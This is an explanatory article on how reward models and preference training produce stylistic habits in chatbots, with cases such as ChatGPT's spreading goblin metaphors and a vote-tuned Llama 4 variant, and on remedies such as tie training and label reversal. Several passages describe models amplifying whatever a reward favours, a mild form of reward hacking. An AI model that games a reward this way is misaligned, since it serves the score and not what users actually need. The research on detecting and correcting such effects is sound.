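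Clark and colleagues also translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with the same content. The paraphrases generally had fewer of these features, which suggests that plainer wording was available. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so part of this reduction would probably occur with any unusual text. But text from the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3 showed little or no reduction in rare word sequences. Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruction-trained version than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model. However, the base model wrote only essays, and the comparison does not separate the steps of later training.

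If annotators favour familiar wording, as the HelpSteer ratings suggest, training on their choices should make rare word sequences less common. Clark and colleagues instead suspect that the rare sequences come from training in which a program checks answers to mathematics and coding problems. Such training rewards a correct answer even if people find it hard to read, and limits on length may favour dense wording.

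Researchers tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a drift penalty, the model learned to leave out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions used in training. It did the same in similar constructions that the training did not include, but the habit spread to only one of four unrelated kinds of phrasing. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make wording denser, but not that this happened in the commercial models.

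Developers also change such habits on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and Wu and colleagues note that Anthropic's release page for Opus 5.5 responds to complaints about opaque phrasing. Deliberately correcting one habit could also leave another strong. According to *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a report by the marketing firm Graphite, GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but describes things by negation 12 times as often as human writers do.

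### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The clearest public link between a reward and a verbal habit comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The company later found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

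The setting's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward designed to encourage this personality. When it compared answers to the same problems with and without the two words, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing a creature word in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This kind of covariance between a behaviour and the reward makes the behaviour more common under optimisation.

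OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. The company found many such mentions in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common in a model's answers, and some of those answers then become examples for further training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. It added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

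This account is good evidence that the habit grew during reinforcement learning and that a reward favoured it. It does not mention near-ties or explain how OpenAI produced the reward's scores. A reward for playfulness could favour goblin metaphors even if no annotator had compared two equally good answers. OpenAI deliberately trained a playful personality, but the goblin metaphors were a side effect.

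### A chatbot tuned for votes

Meta's April 2025 announcement of its Llama 4 models, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, reported a score of 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena) for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta described this one as optimised for chat.

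LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the variant. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the variant's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. So a developer that tried to please voters ended up with a heavily styled chatbot. This fits the amplification argument, since formatting and emojis had only modest effects on votes in the French arena data.

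But the case is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the goblins are. LMArena's statement establishes what Meta was optimising for, but not how. The style could have come from a reward model trained on votes, from supervised examples or from a system prompt. The published comparisons contain the variant's answers and the votes on them, but not its training data, so they cannot show whether near-ties in that data taught it to write this way.

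### Supervised examples and recycled answers

A habit in a preference-trained model is weak evidence that preference training created it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up from supervised examples. Later DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

Models can also pick up habits from other models' answers. An engineer at Pangram, which makes software to detect AI text, told Oremus that training on such answers makes a habit very hard to remove. Oremus also reports a theory that doesn't depend on annotators or copying. When a model writes one word at a time, "This is not just" may be an easier way to continue a sentence than giving a precise description immediately. This would apply to base models too, since they generate text the same way, so the low rates of the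 Mandarin construction in the open base models count against the theory as a full explanation.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), traits rarely grew over repeated rounds of supervised training on recycled answers, but often did when the same model went through repeated rounds of DPO. If this holds for commercial models, supervised training may mainly pass a habit on, while preference training makes it grow.

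A habit that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini share may therefore have started in one company's reward and reached the others through training data.

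## What happens when near-ties are labelled differently?

If annotators teach a reward model to favour headings by choosing answers with headings in near-ties, picking the winners of such pairs at random should teach it that headings don't matter. Moya and colleagues turned this prediction into a method called tie training. The developer collects pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in style, picks each winner at random, and mixes these pairs with the ordinary ones. The loss stays the same, so the rest of the training does not have to change.

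### Why a coin toss lowers the style weight

Suppose a reward model scores a styled answer 1 point higher than an equally good plain one, and a coin flip decides which is labelled the winner. The loss is 0.31 if the styled answer wins and 1.31 if the plain one wins, for an average of 0.81. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 whichever one wins. Any gap between the two scores increases the average loss, because a wrong prediction raises the loss more than a right one lowers it.

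For a score gap of m, the average push back towards equal scores is ½ × tanh(m/2). This is zero when the scores are equal and approaches ½ when they are far apart. The push acts only on features that differ between the two answers, so it does not change the substance weight if their substance really is equal.

Moya and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the style weight survives:

remaining share of the style weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

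α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in style within those pairs, and σ² is the same average for the ties. If 75% of the pairs are ordinary and σ² is five times λ, the limit is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 0.375. To cut the style weight to a tenth at the same ratio of σ² to λ, the developer would need a dataset in which about 64% of the pairs are ties.

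Adding 333 ties of this kind to the 1,000 choices in the worked example lowers the exact style weight from 0.512 to 0.185, but the substance weight only from 0.432 to 0.409. The reward model then scores the better, plain answer above the worse, styled one, even though the annotator's biased choices are still in the data. If the ties differed in style no more than ordinary pairs do, about one pair in six would have to be a tie for the two weights to be equal.

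The formula assumes that score differences are small and that style features vary equally and independently. In simulations with a linear model, the measured reductions matched the formula.

### Does it work in a language model?

Moya and colleagues trained a small Llama model with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, made no difference to quality. But in the training data, better hotels almost always had newer buildings, larger lobbies and so on. The researchers then tested the model on hotels where this correlation was the same, absent or reversed.

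In each tie, the two hotels were nearly equal in quality, but one had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. For comparison, the researchers also made ties in which these details still followed the small difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
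| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties whose details follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties whose details contrast strongly | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

With strongly contrasting ties, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 22.5 points and ordinary accuracy barely changed. Extra data alone cannot explain the gain, because the other kind of tie added just as much data and helped less. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties produced about half the gain that 50% did.

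Tie training also helped the small neural network that adding ordinary data had failed to improve. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, its accuracy on reversed pairs rose from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets.

The hotel experiment tests the remedy more directly than the cause. The labels on the ordinary pairs always followed true quality, so nobody had broken ties by style. The irrelevant details probably gained weight because they tracked quality and were easy for the model to use.

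*From Lists to Emojis* provides evidence that consistent labels do the opposite. About 100 pairs that differed only in formatting taught a reward model to favour lists, because the formatted answer was always labelled as better. Pairs of equal substance can therefore teach a reward model to favour style or suppress that preference, depending on how developers label them. But the two experiments used different models and features, so they isolate the effect of the labels less well than a single experiment would.

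### Which ties are worth adding?

Training on a tie has no effect on a model that already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first and use it to score both answers in every candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest score gaps, then train a new model on those ties and the ordinary pairs.

They prove that this is the best ranking on average for a developer who knows only the scores, if the style differences in the ties follow the same pattern as those in ordinary pairs. Another ranking, which takes more computation, also estimates how the whole model would respond to each tie. It did about as well as the first on a new hotel task and slightly worse on a task with emojis.

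The emoji task used real prompts and answers from a safety dataset, and the safe answer always won. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamonds into each answer, usually more into the safe one. Each tie compared a safe answer with a copy of it without the diamonds. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama model, trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs and some of 2,000 candidate ties, when the correlation between diamonds and safety was reversed.

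| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

A model that had learned to dislike diamonds would also do well on the reversed test. The researchers therefore ran another test in which diamonds had no relation to safety, so that a bias in either direction would lower the score. The 500 selected ties still did better than 500 random ones, by 81.3% to 77.5% on emojis and 92.9% to 85.7% on hotels. The selected ties also did better on both tasks in a single run with a larger Qwen model.

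On the emoji task, adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% when the correlation stayed the same as in training. Some loss is expected, because diamonds helped predict the winner in that case. The hotel task showed no such loss.

Adding ties to a finished model worked less well than training with them from the start. When the researchers continued training the emoji model with ties, its accuracy without the correlation rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but the average squared score gap between answers that differed only in diamonds also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. Training from the start with the same ties reduced that gap to 0.7. A developer who checked only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the continued model had stopped using diamonds.

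### Is it enough to discard close pairs?

Developers already discard many ties, which is simpler than collecting new ones. Suppose the annotator in the worked example can declare a tie, and does so in 400 of the 800 pairs where they see no difference. They still decide the other 400 by style 65% of the time.

| What the developer does | Substance weight | Style weight | Style relative to substance |
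|---|---|---|---|
| Forces a choice on every pair | 0.432 | 0.512 | 1.19 |
| Discards the declared ties | 0.729 | 0.461 | 0.63 |
| Labels the declared ties at random | 0.412 | 0.251 | 0.61 |

Discarding the ties helps mainly by raising the substance weight, since informed choices then make up a third of the data instead of a fifth. Labelling the ties at random halves the style weight but also slightly lowers the substance weight. Both methods lead to almost the same balance between the two weights.

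The reason is that one answer in each of these declared ties is better, and the annotator has missed it. Labelling the pair by coin toss teaches the reward model to ignore that difference in quality as well as the difference in style. Random labels are clearly better than discarding the pairs only if the tied answers differ less in substance, relative to their difference in style, than the answers in ordinary pairs do. Developers who turn their discarded ties into training data should therefore not expect the same results as the hotel experiment, where the researchers knew each hotel's quality and made the contrast in irrelevant details as large as possible.

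Discarding close pairs also leaves any style signal in the remaining data intact. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a collection of 700,000 pairs whose creators had already removed pairs with similar quality scores, where scores were available. The longer answer still won about 60% of the time. Longer answers may often have been better, but a reward model that recognises quality poorly could still learn to reward length from these pairs.

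### The same pairs with three kinds of label

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, come closest to comparing different labels on the same close pairs. They trained a language model to answer questions about documents it had studied. Each training pair labelled the reference answer as better than the model's own answer. An AI judge found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO was therefore teaching the model to avoid many of its own correct answers.

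Their solution was to reverse the winner in the style-only pairs and give each reversed pair a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of all pairs with a real factual difference. If p is one third, the weight is one half. The pairs with factual differences then push the model towards the reference style as strongly as the reversed pairs push it away, so only the factual differences have an effect at the start of training.

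Before preference training, the model answered 56.2% of questions about a set of long stories correctly. Ordinary DPO reached 56.5% at best. Discarding the style-only pairs never raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points in any setting the researchers tried. Reversing the labels on those pairs raised it to 59.2% in the main run and to an average of 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

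The contrast was sharper on questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. The style-only share for these questions was 85%. Ordinary DPO reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the method with reversed pairs raised it to 98.2%.

The labels on near-ties clearly mattered in this case. The comparison does not fully isolate their effect, because the method also included a penalty that stopped the model's correct answers from becoming less likely. Yamamoto and Kawahara also did not test random labels, and their model's task was to recall facts rather than satisfy readers.

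Reversing the labels can cancel the style signal completely, while randomising them only shrinks it, but reversal is riskier. It cancels the signal only if the difference in style is roughly the same in every pair. Random labels stop shifting the scores once the score gap is zero, but reversed labels can keep shifting them until the model penalises the style. In early runs, reversal also penalised the end-of-answer marker, because every reference answer finished the same way. The model then repeated one sentence up to the length limit, until the researchers left the marker out of the calculation.

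### Recording ties and the strength of a preference

A developer can also keep a tie in the data as a third outcome. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ × e^(r_B))

The chance of a tie is one minus the combined chances that A wins and that B wins. The parameter θ is at least 1, and a larger value makes ties more common. When θ = 2 and the scores are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie are equally likely. A tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so fitting recorded ties pulls the scores closer together. Random labels have a similar effect but add noise.

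Liu, Ge and Zhu also calculate the error that results when developers force annotators to choose and fit the ordinary model. Assuming annotators break ties at random, they find that the model underestimates the score difference between answers. With θ = 2, it estimates a true difference of 1 as about 0.90, and the error never exceeds 0.22. The researchers offer a correction for data without recorded ties, but it adjusts only the size of the score differences, so it would not remove the style weight if annotators had broken those ties by style.

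In their experiments, models trained with the tie-aware formula outperformed models trained with the ordinary one. The researchers had too little human data with labelled ties, so they used other language models to label the ties. The result supports recording ties, but it does not show how well human annotators would recognise them.

A developer can also use the strength of annotators' preferences. Meta trained Llama 2's reward model to score the winner higher by a larger margin when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. In the worked example, suppose the developer requires an extra margin of 1 in the 200 pairs where the annotator saw a difference, and none in the rest. The substance weight rises from 0.432 to 0.642. Substance now outweighs style, although the style weight also rises slightly, to 0.533.

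A margin therefore gives informed choices more weight but doesn't correct the others. It also depends on annotators accurately rating how much better their chosen answer is. An annotator who calls an answer "much better" because of its headings would add a larger margin to the wrong pair.

### Can developers get ties without comparing close answers?

Liu and colleagues' *RRM* (robust reward model) adds training pairs that can be labelled without judging quality. Some of these combine the current prompt with two answers written for other prompts, and are labelled a tie because neither answer addresses the prompt. In others, an answer to the current prompt beats an answer to a different one. Answers of every style win and lose in the added pairs, so style stops being a useful clue.

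The additions raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, up from 33.5%, and its answers were nearly 30% shorter.

The ties contributed very little to the improvement. Without them, the win rate was still 51.7% and scores on a separate test of conversation were slightly higher, so most of the gain must have come from the pairs with one relevant answer. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues point out that their theory does not cover *RRM*'s ties, because answers to unrelated prompts differ in content as well as style. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against tie training itself.

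Another way to obtain ties is to judge answers one at a time, as Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did for AI-generated video in *SoliReward*. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on a specific quality, such as whether the movement was physically plausible. The researchers then paired the videos, treating a pass and a fail as a win for the pass, and two passes as a tie. Each tie counts as half a win for each video, which has the same average effect as picking the winner by coin toss.

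If every training pair compares a pass with a fail, the ordinary loss doesn't stop the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high scores because of some shortcut. A video generator trained on those scores would then imitate the shortcut. Lian and colleagues addressed this by treating two passes as a tie, and the scores of passing videos became more concentrated. They did not treat two fails as a tie, because one failing video can be much worse than another.

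Their annotators agreed 77% of the time when judging pass or fail but only 55% of the time when comparing two videos, and pass/fail agreement was still higher after correction for chance. On physical plausibility and deformed subjects, the full system reached 78.5% accuracy on familiar kinds of video, against 67.4% for the best existing reward model they tested. The system also used new data and a new network design, so this result does not isolate the effect of the ties.

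The weakness of this approach for chatbots is that two acceptable answers are often not equally good. Treating every pair of passing answers as a tie would teach a reward model to ignore differences above the pass mark, such as a clearer explanation or the mention of an important exception.

### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Every version of tie training needs someone to decide that two answers are equally good, and a judge swayed by style can get this wrong. Suppose a judge calls two answers equal when one has an extra step of style and the other has an extra half-step of substance. Random labels push the scores of these two answers together, and the scores are equal when the style weight is half the substance weight. More ties from this judge would bring the reward model closer to the judge's own weighting of style and substance instead of removing the style weight.

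That may still be an improvement. In the worked example, style starts at 1.19 times the weight of substance, so a judge who gives style half the weight of substance would roughly halve the problem. Careful judges can therefore help correct the choices of hurried ones, if they are less swayed by style.

A critic asked the researchers behind tie training about a case in which quick and careful judgements are both imperfect and tend to make the same mistakes. They agreed that tie training cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available, but said it would reduce the weight on whatever sways only the quick judgements. They also said the method is meant for models that learn the wrong lesson from good labels, not for labels that are themselves wrong. Breaking near-ties by style causes both problems when annotators miss a difference in substance.

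Another objection was that the method works by changing the data to weaken the correlation, which the critic thought was close to cheating. The researchers replied that this change is especially easy to make. A developer can weaken a stylistic feature's correlation without identifying the feature, as long as some of the tied answers differ in it. This is an advantage over training pairs designed to counter a named bias, since reward models may respond to habits of phrasing that nobody has listed.

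Developers can avoid some of the judging by editing answers. Removing bold text or emojis leaves every word in place, so the substance is almost certainly the same. Length and tone are harder to edit, because a shorter version may lose a useful point and a more confident one may hide uncertainty. The researchers suggest asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and then having people or AI judges check that the quality is the same. But an AI judge is a poor choice for this check if rewriting an answer as a list can reverse its verdict.

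Moya and colleagues found that the ties do not have to be exact. In a simulation where the tied answers differed slightly in substance and much more in style, the style weight still shrank about as much as their formula predicted. They do not establish how large the difference in substance can be before the method stops working. All of their language-model experiments used features they had added or controlled, such as lobby sizes and blue diamonds. In ordinary preference data, style and substance are harder to separate, and nobody has a list of true qualities to check the ties against.

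### Should style count for nothing?

If readers find headings useful, random labels train the reward model to ignore a preference that users want the chatbot to respect. Tie training would train it to score two correct medical answers equally, even when a patient prefers the clearer one.

One response is to use fewer ties. By the formula, if ties have five times the usual style variance, a 10% share of ties leaves at most 64% of the style weight, and a 50% share leaves at most 17%. A developer could add only enough ties that style still decides between equally good answers but cannot make up for a serious mistake. The right amount would depend on how much readers value the style, which the developer cannot learn from the ties or the original choices.

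A developer can also choose which features vary within the ties. Labelling an answer as tied with a copy that lacks its fake references would teach the reward model to ignore useless decoration, but doing the same with the numbered steps in a recipe would erase a useful preference. The choice can depend on the prompt. French arena voters liked code blocks for coding but not for writing, so a developer might tie answers with and without code blocks only for writing prompts.

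Scoring style separately would keep the information without mixing it into the main reward. ODIN, an existing method that Liu and colleagues compared with theirs, trains one score for length and another for quality. A policy trained on the quality score won 48.3% of length-corrected comparisons, against 33.5% for the ordinary reward model and 52.5% for *RRM*. ODIN handles only length, which is easy to count. A separate score for useful formatting would need labels from readers who knew the answers were equally correct and chose only the format they preferred to read.
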